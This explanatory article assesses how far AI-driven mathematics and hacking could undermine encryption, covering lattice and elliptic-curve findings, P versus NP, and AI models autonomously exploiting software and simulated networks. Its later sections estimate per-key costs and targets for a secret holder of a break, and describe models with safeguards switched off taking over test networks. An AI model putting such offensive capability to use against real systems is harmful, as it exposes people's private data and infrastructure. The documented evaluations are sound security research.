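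Either way, both records came from better engineering of a known algorithm, the number field sieve. Its running time for a number N is roughly

exp(1.923 × (ln N)^(1/3) × (ln ln N)^(2/3)),

where ln is the natural logarithm and exp(x) means e to the power x. For an 896-bit number, ln N is about 621, and the logarithm of 621 is 6.43. The cube root of 621 is 8.53, and 6.43 to the power two-thirds is 3.46. Multiplying these by 1.923 gives 56.7. The same steps for 1,024 bits give 60.1. The difference is 3.4, and e^3.4 is about 30, so a 1,024-bit key takes about 30 times as much work.

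| Key size | Exponent | Work compared with 896 bits |
|---|---|---|
| 829 bits (2020 record) | 54.8 | 0.15 |
| 862 bits | 55.8 | 0.4 |
| 896 bits | 56.7 | 1 |
| 1,024 bits | 60.1 | 30 |
| 2,048 bits | 81.0 | 35,000,000,000 |

The 2020 record took about 2,700 years of processor time. Scaling up from that figure, researchers can estimate that a 1,024-bit key would take around 540,000 processor-years, or a little over six months on a million processors. These estimates are rough because the formula leaves out some slowly changing factors and the cost of the memory. An attack on this scale would be expensive but possible for a large company or a state, and graphics chips should make it cheaper. Weis said that many organisations with data centres full of these chips could now attack 1,024-bit keys.

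Even if the computation needed to factor a 2,048-bit key, NIST's recommended minimum, fell tenfold every year for ten years, it would still be more than an 896-bit key requires now. Better engineering of the number field sieve therefore won't endanger ordinary RSA keys any time soon. A faster algorithm might, but the formula can't be used to determine whether one exists.

### Attacks that work only at enormous sizes

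On 30 November Anthropic published four papers on lattices, the grids behind the post-quantum standards ML-KEM and ML-DSA. An unreleased Claude model found the results, and computers have checked the proofs, according to *AI "encryption-breaking" discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (The Record, 2026). One paper describes a new attack that would run on a quantum computer. The other three support the security of some kinds of lattice-based system.

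ML-KEM and ML-DSA use lattices with a repeating algebraic structure, which keeps the keys short and the calculations quick. The attack exploits this structure. If the number of repeating blocks stays fixed, the number of steps it needs grows roughly like n^(log n), where n is the size of each block. That worried people because increasing n would add far less protection than it does against an attack that needs 2ⁿ steps. Ignoring constants and using logarithms to base 2, doubling n from 1,024 to 2,048 raises the number of steps from 2¹⁰⁰ to 2¹²¹, compared with a rise from 2¹⁰²⁴ to 2²⁰⁴⁸ for the 2ⁿ attack.

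The attack's constants can't be ignored in practice. Anthropic had shown the work on 16 November to members of the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), which Newsroom America's *Anthropic Reports Advance in Lattice Cryptography, Says Current Security Systems Unaffected* (2026) describes as a newly formed panel of 21 experts. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) calls the amount of computation required "galactic". Even 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations would fall far short of what the attack needs against the weakest versions of the two standards. Older attacks need much less computation and are already hopeless. The standards also keep n at 256 and get their extra security from adding blocks, so they don't grow in the way that would help this attack.

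At the actual sizes of ML-KEM and ML-DSA, this does worse than known methods, so by the usual definition it is not even a theoretical break of either. The panel expects someone to improve it soon but could not say whether the improvements would ever reach practical sizes. It advised continuing the move to post-quantum methods. Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, advised people already using the standards to do nothing for now, because a mistake made while rushing to replace them is the greater risk. Anthropic has become less confident in the long-term security of structured lattices.

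The panel also reported that Anthropic had found no better attack for ordinary computers on any mainstream lattice system, and no better quantum attack on lattices without the special structure. It considers the lack of a better quantum attack meaningful evidence that lattices without that structure are secure. It has asked AI companies to publish which systems their models failed to break and how much effort the companies put in. A strong model's failure to break a cipher could become one of the better reasons to trust that cipher, but only if outsiders know how much effort went into the attack.

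A more extreme example came in October, when an OpenAI model refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely held conjecture that the time needed to solve certain logic puzzles must grow exponentially with their size. Researchers in Bochum soon used the result to design a method that is, in principle, faster at finding discrete logarithms on elliptic curves (kjfriedo, *Objavili sa subexponenciálne útoky na diskrétny logaritmus na eliptických krivkách*). *Conditional Subexponential Attacks on Structured Learning with Errors* (Smart, 2026), which ChatGPT wrote under the direction of the cryptographer Nigel Smart, extends the idea to lattices but doesn't claim a practical attack.

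None of this helps an attacker. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's algorithm tries every possibility unless the puzzle has at least 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, far more than the roughly 2²⁶⁶ atoms in the observable universe.

### Why the work suits AI

Companies train many of their models by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a problem many times and the training strengthens whatever led to success. This works best when a program can check the answers quickly, as it often can in cryptanalysis. A program can check a factorisation with one division and a stolen key with one decryption. Saarinen gives this as one reason for the sudden improvement, along with models' ability to use mathematical software and their training on the field's published papers.

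Trainers can also raise the difficulty in small steps, asking for an attack on three rounds of a cipher, then four, or on a slightly longer RSA number, so that there is always a problem just beyond what the model can do. These steps also make progress easy to measure. Anthropic and researchers at three universities have built CryptanalysisBench, a collection of ciphers for testing models. Schneier (2026), in *Measuring LLMs’ Ability to Perform Cryptanalysis*, considered the results early but "definitely something to watch". Anthropic wrote in July that models had gone in one year from failing against the most basic ciphers to finding flaws that experts had missed.

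An attack is much harder to check when it needs too much computation to run. That is why people took a month to verify the AES result, but could test the HAWK and LEA attacks by recovering a key. Human researchers face the same difficulty. In June, Ling's team published an apparently fast attack on HAWK that relied on several untested assumptions. Saarinen spent two days building it with AI help and found that it was not fast, because one crucial step succeeded in only 17 of 2,467 attempts at a toy size and in none of 51 attempts at twice that size. AI will probably produce more false alarms like this, but it also helps people expose them faster.

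### The weakness that nobody has published

On 2 December the NSA and two other US government bodies announced that AI companies had told them of new findings that affect "some cryptographic systems currently in use". Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, noted that it was unclear whether these were the findings in the lattice papers. Three days later Anthropic and OpenAI said that they were not. The two companies had separately found other weaknesses, which do not affect the post-quantum standards. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, which the NSA had briefed, supported their account. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'*, reported that the centre's chief technical officer, Ollie Whitehouse, called the discovery new and valid.

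Anthropic, OpenAI and two governments agree that an encryption method people use today has a mathematical weakness, but their statements do not name the method. The best public evidence of which method it is comes from the New York Times, whose unnamed sources said on 7 December that the weakness affects a "weaker version" of elliptic-curve cryptography. *AI Labs Have Reportedly Made a Breakthrough That Threatens Today’s Encryption* (Tangermann, 2026) summarises the report. Anthropic had reportedly known about the weakness since at least October, and OpenAI replicated the finding in November. The companies have declined to give exact dates.

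"Replicated" does not quite match the companies' own word, "separately". If OpenAI's researchers already knew that elliptic curves had a weakness, they had a large head start, and their success is weaker evidence of how soon a third group might find it unaided.

The NSA's advice is at least consistent with the newspaper's account. The agency still accepts larger versions of some older methods, including 3,072-bit RSA, as a stopgap, which would be odd if it thought RSA had failed. *Did AI rediscover a cryptographic attack NSA had known since 2015?* (Wang, 2026) also cites a Financial Times report that RSA is unaffected. But the advice can't confirm which method is weak. None of the methods it tells operators to remove is currently approved for the government's most sensitive systems anyway.

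A "weaker version" could still be a common one. The phrase could mean a version with shorter keys, and Wang points out that Chrome, Firefox, Signal and WhatsApp have long used 256-bit curves by default.

*Cryptography rumors are getting more specific* (Cook, 2026) relays speculation that a new algorithm goes further, cutting the security of an elliptic-curve key from half its length in bits to a third. A 256-bit key would then give about 85 bits of security instead of 128, and breaking it would take roughly seven trillion times less work. Eli Ben-Sasson, who runs the blockchain company StarkWare, has suggested the same reduction, according to EconoTimes' *StarkWare CEO Warns Potential Algorithm Could Threaten 256-Bit Elliptic-Curve Systems* (2026). The two accounts may well come from the same source, so their agreement is weak evidence.

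Cook estimates that breaking one key would cost between $10 million and $1 billion if the rumour is true. *New RSA number factored* puts the 862-bit RSA number at 74 bits of security, so an 85-bit key would take about 2,000 times as much work to break. A government might pay Cook's estimated price for the key that signs a major company's software, and a thief might pay it for a very large bitcoin wallet. Nobody could pay it millions of times over, so the break would be practical only for a few valuable targets.

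An attack like that would also explain the official messages, which are otherwise hard to reconcile. The US agencies said that the new capabilities have "real implications" for digital security, and the NSA told operators of sensitive systems to speed up their replacement plans at once. But the agencies also said there was no "immediate and widespread threat", which doesn't rule out an immediate threat to a few targets or a widespread one later. Anthropic and OpenAI went a little further and said the weaknesses were not an immediate threat to the public. All of them had reasons to avoid causing a panic. *The AI encryption scare* (Newkey-Burden, 2026) reports that bitcoin fell sharply anyway.

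The public still does not know what the attack costs, which curves it works on, or whether anyone has used it on a real key. It is also unclear whether the AI companies were the first to find the weakness. Wang suspects that the NSA has known of it since at least 2015, when the agency left 256-bit curves off its list of approved methods. The omission is some evidence for this, but the NSA might have dropped the curves out of ordinary caution, and Whitehouse called the discovery new.

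## Could a single discovery break most encryption at once?

The weakness that Anthropic and OpenAI are keeping secret reportedly affects only elliptic curves. Reading nearly all encrypted data would probably take a discovery that works against several families of encryption methods. A fast enough general method for solving puzzles whose answers are easy to check would defeat almost all of them, but few theorists expect one to exist. It is easier to imagine a discovery that breaks all practical public-key methods but leaves symmetric encryption intact.

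### P versus NP

The most far-reaching discovery would be a practical method that settled a 55-year-old question by showing that P equals NP. P is the set of problems that a computer can solve quickly, and NP is the set whose answers it can check quickly. "Quickly" means that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of n, such as n² or n⁵, where n is the length of the problem in bits. *AI's assault on the impossible* (Basu and Sabin, 2026) illustrates the difference with Sudoku, where a puzzle can take painstaking work to solve but a finished grid takes seconds to check. If P equals NP, every answer that is quick to check is also quick to find. Most computer scientists believe the two sets are different.

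Someone who has intercepted an encrypted message and knows how it begins can quickly check a key by trying it and seeing whether the right opening appears. If P equals NP, there is also a quick way to find the key. *The Five Worlds of Impagliazzo* (Andrews, 2011) explains that, more generally, any function that is easy to calculate would then be easy to reverse, so one-way functions could not exist.

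A fast method for solving one kind of puzzle, called 3-SAT, would be enough, because a programmer can translate any NP problem into it. 许 (2026), in *OpenAI用AI反驳了支撑计算机科学近30年的基础性假设*, describes 3-SAT as a set of switches and a list of rules. Each rule names three switches and a position for each, and at least one of the three must be in its named position. In an attack on AES, some switches would stand for the bits of the key and the rest for the cipher's intermediate results. The rules would allow only settings in which the key encrypts the message's known opening into the intercepted text. The attacker sets the first key switch to 0 and checks whether the puzzle still has a solution. If it doesn't, that bit must be 1. Repeating this for each bit, while keeping the bits already found, recovers a 256-bit key in 256 checks.

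### Why a proof would not open any data

A method for finding keys can be fast in the technical sense and still be too slow to use. Suppose one method takes n⁵ steps and another takes n¹², where n is the length of the key in bits. Either would prove that P equals NP. For a 256-bit key, the first method takes 2⁴⁰ steps, or about a trillion, which a machine running a trillion steps a second would finish in about one second. The second takes 2⁹⁶ steps, which would take the same machine 2.5 billion years and a million such machines 2,500 years.

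Even n⁵ steps might be less alarming than it looks, because the puzzle has to describe the whole cipher as well as the key. If that description took 2¹⁵ (about 33,000) bits, solving the puzzle would take 2⁷⁵ steps, or 1,200 years on one machine. A state with a million machines could break each key in about ten hours.

Defenders could also lengthen their keys. In the simple version of the example, a key of about 1,600 bits would raise the n¹² attack to 2¹²⁸ steps, the level cryptographers aim for today. Against the n⁵ attack, the key would need to be about 51 million bits, or six megabytes.

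A proof that P equals NP might show that a fast method exists without supplying one. Work that Neil Robertson and Paul Seymour began in the 1980s, for example, implies that quick tests exist for many questions about networks, such as whether one can be built in three dimensions without any knotted loops, but does not identify them.

If P equals NP, we already know a method of finding keys that is fast in the theoretical sense, but it is far too slow for an attacker to use. Leonid Levin described it in 1973. It runs every possible program side by side and checks whatever they produce. The delay roughly doubles with each extra bit in the length of the program that eventually succeeds. If that program were 1,000 bits long, which is shorter than this paragraph, Levin's method would be about 2¹⁰⁰⁰ times slower than the program alone.

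Nicky Mouha, a former NIST cryptographer, told Basu and Sabin that a proof that P equals NP would make almost all cryptography "theoretically breakable, though not necessarily broken in practice". October's results on 3-SAT show how wide the gap between theory and practice can be. OpenAI and then Anthropic, in *A 2ᵒ⁽ⁿ⁾ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis. A running time such as 2^(n/log n) grows more slowly than exponentially but still outgrows every fixed power of n, so the refutations don't show that P equals NP. They also don't recover any keys, given the enormous sizes Szeider calculated.

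### The rumours of November 2026

In late November, people claimed online that an AI company had proved P = NP and was hiding it. Others claimed that RSA had been broken, but *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (Martin, 2026) reported that this was false. The rumours drew on real events. On 23 November, Anthropic and OpenAI had each published a proof of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic analogue of P ≠ NP. Two days later, the complexity theorist Scott Aaronson wrote that he was "virtually certain" the companies were withholding cryptographic "bombshells".

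Aaronson was more careful about the details than many who repeated this. In *Every call* (2026), he had specific information about only one breakthrough, which posed no imminent danger to systems in use. It turned out to be the lattice work that Anthropic published on 30 November. He had heard rumours of worse but could not trace where they came from. He also expected a proof that P and NP are different, whereas the rumour was that they are equal. *Galaxy Research Head Alex Thorn Says AI Cryptography, P=NP Claims Lack Evidence* (EconoTimes, 2026) reported that Thorn, whose firm deals in digital assets, had found no paper, announcement or demonstration behind the P = NP rumour.

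The suspicion was partly right, since Anthropic and OpenAI were withholding something. But their statement did not mention P versus NP, and they said the post-quantum standards were unaffected. A practical method for solving all NP problems would defeat those standards too. A proof that gave no practical method would be consistent with what they said, but there is no public evidence of one.

### Impagliazzo's five worlds

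A proof that P differs from NP would not guarantee that secure encryption is possible. In *A Personal View of Average-Case Complexity* (1995), Impagliazzo pointed out that a problem can be easy in most cases even if no quick method solves every case. Encryption needs problems that are hard in almost every case, because people pick their keys at random. Impagliazzo described five worlds we might be living in, and illustrated them with a contest in which a teacher tries to embarrass the young mathematician Gauss by setting him a problem he can't solve and then showing him the answer.

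Algorithmica is a hypothetical world in which P equals NP or something equally useful is true. Any problem whose answer can be checked quickly can also be solved quickly there, so ordinary encryption, both symmetric and public-key, fails, and so do digital signatures.

Hard problems exist in Heuristica, but they are rare. Gauss's teacher would have to spend about as long finding one as Gauss would spend solving it. A cipher protects almost nobody if only one key in a billion is hard to find, so encryption fails in Heuristica too, even though P differs from NP.

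Pessiland has plenty of hard problems, but nobody can create one together with its answer. That rules out encryption, because the intended recipient needs a key that makes the problem easy. *Impagliazzo's Five Worlds* (2004) ranks Pessiland as the worst of the five, because people there can neither solve these problems quickly nor keep secrets.

In the hypothetical world called Minicrypt, one-way functions exist, so a person can start with an answer and create a problem from it that others can't feasibly solve. This is enough for symmetric encryption and digital signatures, but two strangers can't safely agree on a key while someone listens.

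In Cryptomania, the teacher and a favourite pupil can discuss a problem in front of the whole class and both end up knowing the answer, while Gauss, who hears every word, does not. Portela (2016), in *A Personal View of Average-Case Complexity*, describes Gauss as "utterly defeated". Every kind of cryptography described so far can exist in this world.

Our world appears to be Cryptomania, but the only evidence is that nobody has published a quick attack on every public-key method. A proof that P differs from NP would rule out Algorithmica in its strict form and leave the other four worlds possible. It also wouldn't guarantee that any particular method is secure. Factoring, for instance, is probably not among the hardest problems in NP, so RSA could be broken even if P differs from NP.

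The proof might also guarantee very little at the sizes people use. The VP ≠ VNP result concerns the permanent, a calculation on an n-by-n grid of numbers. According to Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, Anthropic showed that the number of additions and multiplications needed to compute it must grow at least as fast as exp((ln n)^(4/3)), ignoring constants. That eventually exceeds every fixed power of n, but for a 256-by-256 grid it is only about 18,000. A guarantee of the same form for 256-bit keys would not rule out an attack that a phone could finish in under a millisecond. Even a guarantee that weak may be some way off, since Varun Kanade of Oxford thinks P versus NP itself needs new methods, according to 张 (2026), in *两大AI公司同日公布“VP≠VNP”问题证明*.

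### Why public-key encryption is the more doubtful kind

AI Frontiers describes a broad consensus that we live in Minicrypt or Cryptomania, because it would be surprising if all of the many ways to scramble data had a flaw. The commentary quotes Schneier's description of symmetric ciphers as "so much nonlinear muddle", which even aliens with better mathematics might fail to untangle. Existing software offers some support for this view, since programs can now solve 3-SAT puzzles from chip design with millions of switches but make no progress on the full AES.

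Public-key methods depend on mathematical regularity. In the Diffie–Hellman exchange, both sides reach the same secret because raising 5 to the power 6 and then to the power 7 gives the same result as using the powers in the opposite order. Thorough scrambling would destroy that regularity, which is why so few mathematical problems are suitable.

The candidates are also less independent than the list of methods suggests. Shor's algorithm defeats both factoring and discrete logarithms because both problems contain a hidden repeating pattern. Lattice methods, McEliece and HQC (NIST's chosen backup for ML-KEM) all rely on the difficulty of solving linear equations that contain errors. Nobody has published an attack that works on all three, but a new idea about such equations could conceivably weaken both the main post-quantum standard and its backup.

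Strangers in Minicrypt could still agree on a secret key, but with limited security. In 1974 Ralph Merkle, then a student at Berkeley, proposed that the sender transmit a large number of small puzzles, each hiding a label and a key. The recipient solves one at random and announces its label, so both know which key to use. If there are a billion puzzles and each takes a billion steps, an eavesdropper has to solve about half of them, which would take the trillion-a-second machine about six days. But the sender would have to transmit tens of gigabytes for every connection, and theorists have shown that no scheme using a one-way function purely as a black box can give the two sides a much larger advantage over an eavesdropper.

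### Three kinds of collapse

| What breaks | What falls | What stands |
|---|---|---|
| Elliptic curves only | Key exchanges that rely on curves alone, including recorded ones; curve signatures, including most cryptocurrencies' | RSA, ML-KEM, ML-DSA, AES and hashes; key exchanges that mix curves with ML-KEM |
| All practical public-key methods | Key agreement between strangers, including recorded exchanges; RSA, curve and lattice signatures | AES with keys delivered another way; disks locked with strong passwords; hash-based signatures |
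| Symmetric encryption and hashes too | Encrypted disks and backups; all ordinary digital signatures | One-time pads; data kept physically out of reach |

The failure of one family is the most likely of these, and if the reports about elliptic curves are right, it has partly happened. Aaronson thinks it would be astonishing luck if all of today's methods survived AI mathematicians. Other families could replace a broken one, though sometimes with drawbacks. If attackers learned to exploit the repeating structure in ML-KEM's lattices, designers could use lattices without it, but the keys would be larger. FrodoKEM, which uses such lattices, has public keys of about 15,600 bytes, against 1,184 for the comparable version of ML-KEM. In *Now It Can Be Told*, Aaronson (2026) writes that he never understood why NIST had not accepted the larger keys in the first place.

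A series of separate discoveries could also make all practical public-key methods fail. According to AI Frontiers, NIST estimates that a new algorithm takes 10 to 20 years to come into general use. If attackers broke each replacement within five years, the method in use would usually be a broken one, even if a secure method existed. Stored AES traffic would also be exposed if someone had recorded the key exchange.

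According to AI Frontiers, people in Minicrypt would still sign software and use cryptocurrencies. They could do so only after replacing today's signatures with ones that rely on hashes alone. In the simplest design, the signer picks 256 pairs of random numbers and publishes the hash of each number. To sign a message, the signer hashes it to 256 bits and reveals one number from each pair, the first for a 0 and the second for a 1. Anyone can hash the revealed numbers and compare the results with the published hashes, but a forger would need numbers that the signer never revealed. Each set of pairs can safely sign only one message. SLH-DSA, which NIST standardised in 2024, extends this design to sign many messages, but its signatures take at least 7,856 bytes, compared with 64 for elliptic-curve signatures.

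Symmetric encryption is much less likely to be lost. Breaking AES alone wouldn't be enough, because other ciphers, such as ChaCha20, are built differently and many programs already support them. The holder would need a general and practical way to reverse scrambling, which would mean we live in one of the three worlds that most theorists reject.

Even then, the one-time pad would remain secure. The two sides share a random key as long as the message and use it only once. Shifting the letters of YES by 11, 2 and 7 places gives JGZ. Shifting NAY by 22, 6 and 1 also gives JGZ, and every other three-letter message has shifts that do the same. An eavesdropper who tries every key gets every possible message of that length, and no algorithm can pick out the real one because the encrypted text contains no information about which it is.

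The two sides must exchange the pad beforehand, keep it safe and never reuse it. The Soviet Union reused some pads in the 1940s, which let American codebreakers read parts of thousands of its messages. Storage is no longer an obstacle, since a one-terabyte drive would hold enough key for several lifetimes of text messages between two friends. An embassy could exchange drives in advance, but an online shop could not send one to every potential customer.

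### Life without public-key encryption

If public-key encryption broke but symmetric encryption survived, two people who know each other could still talk privately. AI Frontiers suggests they meet once so one can scan a code from the other's phone. A one-way ratchet like Signal's would still protect their earlier messages from a thief who copied the current key. But the phones would have no safe way to agree on a new secret remotely, so the thief could read new messages until the two met again.

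Meeting in person to share keys doesn't work for the web. A million people and websites would need about 500 billion keys to communicate privately with one another, one for each pair. If each shared a key with a trusted intermediary instead, they would need only a million. Customers might get theirs on a card, much as a SIM card holds a secret shared with the phone company. To reach a bank, the browser would ask the intermediary for a session key. The intermediary would send one copy to the browser and another to the bank, each encrypted with the recipient's key. Universities and companies have used a system like this, called Kerberos, on internal networks since the 1980s. The browser could still show its padlock, and most customers might notice little difference.

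The intermediary, however, would have every session key, so it could read and forge messages or cut someone off from secure communication. AI Frontiers expects governments to see it as a convenient place to impose identity and age checks. In the 1990s the US government proposed the Clipper chip, which would have encrypted phone calls with a key that the government also held. Few people adopted it, partly because they could use public-key software instead. That alternative would not exist in Minicrypt, and a government that controlled the intermediaries could come close to universal access without breaking any encryption.

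Splitting the job among several intermediaries would reduce this danger, and AI Frontiers recommends building such a system now as a standby. But if whoever had the break kept it secret, nobody else would know to switch to the standby.

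## How much protected data could the holder reach?

A break in the mathematics would let the holder decrypt only data that it had already copied. To read the bank customer's password, for example, it would need a recording of the session. The holder could also get into the customer's laptop or the bank's server through a software flaw, without breaking the encryption. AI systems have made much more publicly known progress on this second route, but neither route yet comes close to exposing most protected data.

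### Collecting the data

Collecting a whole region's internet traffic takes a government or a very large telecoms company, though a café owner could copy what a few customers send over the wifi. In 2013 the Guardian reported, from documents Edward Snowden leaked, that the British agency GCHQ had attached probes to more than 200 internet links, each carrying 10 gigabits a second. At full capacity, 200 of these links carry about 21,600 terabytes a day. GCHQ could keep the content for only three days.

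Keeping text is much easier. Suppose a person sends and receives 200 messages a day, and each takes up two kilobytes once encrypted. A year of messages for a billion people would take up 146,000 terabytes, or about $3 million of hard disks at $20 a terabyte. Most internet traffic is video, which a collector can usually recognise from the server's address and the volume of data, and discard without decrypting anything. A state with enough taps could therefore afford to store almost every message that crosses them.

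An AI company that found a way to break most encryption can already read what its own customers send it, but most other traffic never reaches it. To intercept that traffic, it would need help from a government or a telecoms company, or would have to hack one. Hackers working for China broke into at least nine American telecoms companies in a campaign that came to light in 2024. Amazon, Microsoft and Google could reach more protected data because they already store other organisations' files and backups, often along with the keys.

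The holder could read past messages only if someone recorded the encrypted traffic when it was sent. A holder without an archive of that traffic would have to obtain someone else's or start collecting its own.

### What a public-key break would open

With the recordings, the holder could read sessions whose key exchange relied only on the broken method. If that method were elliptic curves, the holder still couldn't read sessions that also use ML-KEM, which by the official estimate already make up most UK internet traffic.

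Files on a locked phone or laptop would mostly stay encrypted too. The device encrypts them with AES, using a key it derives from the passcode and a secret inside a chip, so there is no public-key exchange to attack. Princeton University CITP's *Implications of Quantum Computing for Encryption Policy* (2019) describes an exception called key escrow, in which a device keeps a spare copy of its disk key for the authorities and encrypts that copy with a public key. Someone who copied both the disk and the encrypted key could decrypt the key, and then the disk, once they could break the public-key encryption. Many company backups have the same weakness, because they protect their AES keys with public-key encryption.

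Decrypted traffic can also give the holder access to stored data. A recorded email login contains the user's password, and if the user has not changed it, the holder could sign in and download years of email that it never intercepted. A login code sent to the user's phone would stop many such attempts, and the email provider might notice the others.

Decryption can't reach a conversation in a park, a paper notebook or a computer that has never been online, but hacking into devices sometimes can. A hacked phone can record the people around it, and a USB drive apparently carried Stuxnet, the program that sabotaged Iranian centrifuges, into an isolated network.

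### The price of a key

The cost of decryption is the price per key multiplied by the number of keys. Suppose a person's devices make 500 encrypted connections a day, of which only five carry messages or email worth reading. An eavesdropper can often pick out those five by the server's address. Reading that person's messages and email for a year then takes about 1,800 keys.

| Price per key | Keys for $1 billion | People the holder could read for a year |
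|---|---|---|
| $10 million | 100 | One person, for 20 days |
| $1,000 | 1 million | About 550 |
| $1 | 1 billion | About 550,000 |
| 0.1 cent | 1 trillion | About 550 million |

If breaking each key cost $1,000, the holder would have to choose its targets, and would probably start with ministers, generals and a few executives. If it cost a tenth of a cent, the holder could decrypt the data of everyone in a large country and sort through it afterwards. Princeton University's CITP expected owners of the first quantum computers able to break encryption to save them for the most valuable targets until the cost fell.

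The rumoured attack on elliptic curves belongs in the top row, since Cook estimated that it would cost $10 million to $1 billion a key. The cost would have to fall ten-billion-fold to get from $10 million to a tenth of a cent. If the price of computing halved every two years, that would take about 66 years, but a better algorithm could cut the cost that much all at once.

The price per key can also fall if an attacker can share work between keys. With the standard attack on elliptic curves, breaking a million keys on the same curve takes only about a thousand times as much work as breaking one. If the unpublished attack scaled the same way and one key cost $10 million to break, a million keys would cost about $10,000 each, which is still far too much for mass surveillance.

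Sharing was much more dangerous with the older form of Diffie–Hellman. In 2015 David Adrian and colleagues showed that most of the work of breaking it depends only on the prime number, and many servers were using the same few primes. They estimated that a state could afford to do this work for a 1,024-bit prime. Doing it once, for the most common prime, would have let an eavesdropper read connections to 18% of the million most popular secure websites, with little extra work for each key.

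### Many session keys, few signing keys

Forward secrecy makes mass decryption expensive by increasing the number of keys the holder must break. Under the old version of TLS, one RSA key could unlock a year of recorded sessions at a bank with a million logins a day. If each key cost $1,000 to break, the holder would pay $1,000 for that year of sessions. With a fresh key for each session, it would pay $365 billion.

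Signal's ratchet makes a single conversation harder to decrypt, because an eavesdropper has to record it from the first message and break the encryption in order from there. If the two people took turns a thousand times, the eavesdropper would have to solve about 500 separate discrete logarithms. An intruder on either phone could read the messages without breaking the encryption.

The holder would gain more from each signing key it broke, because one key may authenticate millions of people or devices for years. In 2023 hackers linked to China obtained a Microsoft signing key and used it to forge the digital passes that let users into their email. They got into more than 500 people's mailboxes at 22 organisations and took about 60,000 messages from the US State Department alone. The hackers somehow stole that key, but someone who could break the signature method could calculate one from public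 information.

The spying program Flame, discovered in 2012, spread by posing as an official Windows update. Its makers had forged a Microsoft certificate by exploiting a weakness in an old hash function. If a key that signs updates for 100 million devices cost $10 million to break, that would be ten cents a device, and each device might hold years of messages. Breaking a million session keys at $1,000 each would cost a hundred times as much and open only a million sessions.

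The holder would still have to get the fake update to the devices, by controlling part of the network or the company's update servers. The signing key would also have to use elliptic curves, the broken method, and many software companies use RSA instead.

### Breaking in through software

Schneier points out that in computer security, unlike encryption, the advantage can move from defender to attacker overnight. He wrote in June that AI had shown a "superhuman ability" to find software flaws and write exploits, programs that use a flaw to gain access.

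*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic tested its model. The researchers put a program and its source code on a system with no internet connection and prompted the model, in a short paragraph, to find a security flaw. The model read the code, identified possible flaws and ran the program to check for them. The researchers gave each copy of the model a different file, starting with the files the model had rated most likely to contain flaws, and used a final copy to filter out trivial reports.

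Anthropic's previous model, Claude Opus 4.6, succeeded twice in several hundred attempts to exploit flaws in the part of Firefox that runs JavaScript. Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times in the same test. In another test, on about a thousand open-source projects, it gained full control of ten fully updated programs, while the earlier models gained full control of none.

Mythos Preview found a 17-year-old flaw in FreeBSD, an operating system that many servers use. The flaw let anyone on the internet take complete control of a machine running a common file-sharing service, and Mythos Preview then wrote a working exploit for it without human help. A thousand runs on OpenBSD, a system known for its security, cost less than $20,000 and produced several dozen findings. The most serious was a 27-year-old bug that let a stranger crash the machine but not read anything on it.

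Linux, which runs most of the world's servers, was harder to attack. Mythos Preview found many flaws that an attacker could trigger from outside, but after several thousand scans it couldn't turn any of them into a working remote attack, because Linux has several layers of defence. It did take full control when it started with an ordinary user's account, by combining two to four flaws. Those tests date from April, and Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that OpenAI's newer model found and exploited zero-days that its predecessor had missed in widely used software and mobile systems.

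Carlini and colleagues also found flaws in popular cryptographic software that let an attacker forge certificates or decrypt messages. One of the flaws Anthropic has since published let an attacker forge an elliptic-curve certificate for any website if the victim's software used the wolfSSL library. For those victims, the effect was much the same as if someone had broken elliptic-curve signatures, but the mathematics was sound and a software update fixed the flaw.

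### Taking over a whole network

After finding a flaw in one program, an attacker usually still has to move from one machine to another, collecting passwords and permissions, until it reaches the data it wants. Britain's AI Security Institute tests whether AI models can do this on simulated company networks. In April, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the test on one of them, a small, weakly defended network called The Last Ones.

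The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a much harder test, with stronger security and no planted way in. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) reports that the institute spent five months building the test with a security firm and that the National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design.

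| OpenAI model | Completed runs that succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The fastest run took five hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Constantin adds that the models built and repaired their own tools, which the institute had not seen in its earlier tests.

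Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) lists three reasons for caution. The institute had switched off the model's safeguards, a set-up error gave the model a head start, and no security team was watching the network. The missing safeguards matter for judging what the public could do with the model, but not what the holder could do, because the holder could switch them off too. The lack of a security team matters much more, because a team might have spotted the model and shut it out.

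With that caveat, $1 billion would pay for about six million attacks of this kind at $168 each, compared with 100 elliptic-curve keys at the bottom of Cook's range. The models' hacking ability has also grown quickly. In February the AI Security Institute estimated that the length of hacking tasks leading models could complete reliably had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024.

### The PHP flaws of October 2026

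A single software flaw can sometimes expose a large part of the internet. The programming language PHP runs on the servers behind about 70% of websites. Whittaker (2026), in *PHP had a rough week for security*, writes that researchers noticed several bugs in PHP in 2024 but thought nobody could exploit them, so the bugs went unfixed. This year a team at Calif, a security company, used AI to help turn them into working attacks, called PHP2Shell. Popular AI (2026), in *PHP2Shell*, writes that the attacks threatened to let strangers take control of a server without logging in.

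PHP's maintainers released emergency fixes on 21 October, but *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) dates the first attempted attacks to 17 October. Many organisations took their websites offline as a precaution.

Mass break-ins did not follow. SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* describes the situation in late October, and Irei (2026), in *PHP2Shell postmortem*, asks whether the response was an overreaction. The small amount of damage is weak evidence that it was, because the shutdowns and hurried updates were meant to prevent mass attacks. It is also a poor guide to what a holder could have done, because Calif told the maintainers what it had found, while a holder could have kept the discovery secret and taken its time choosing targets.

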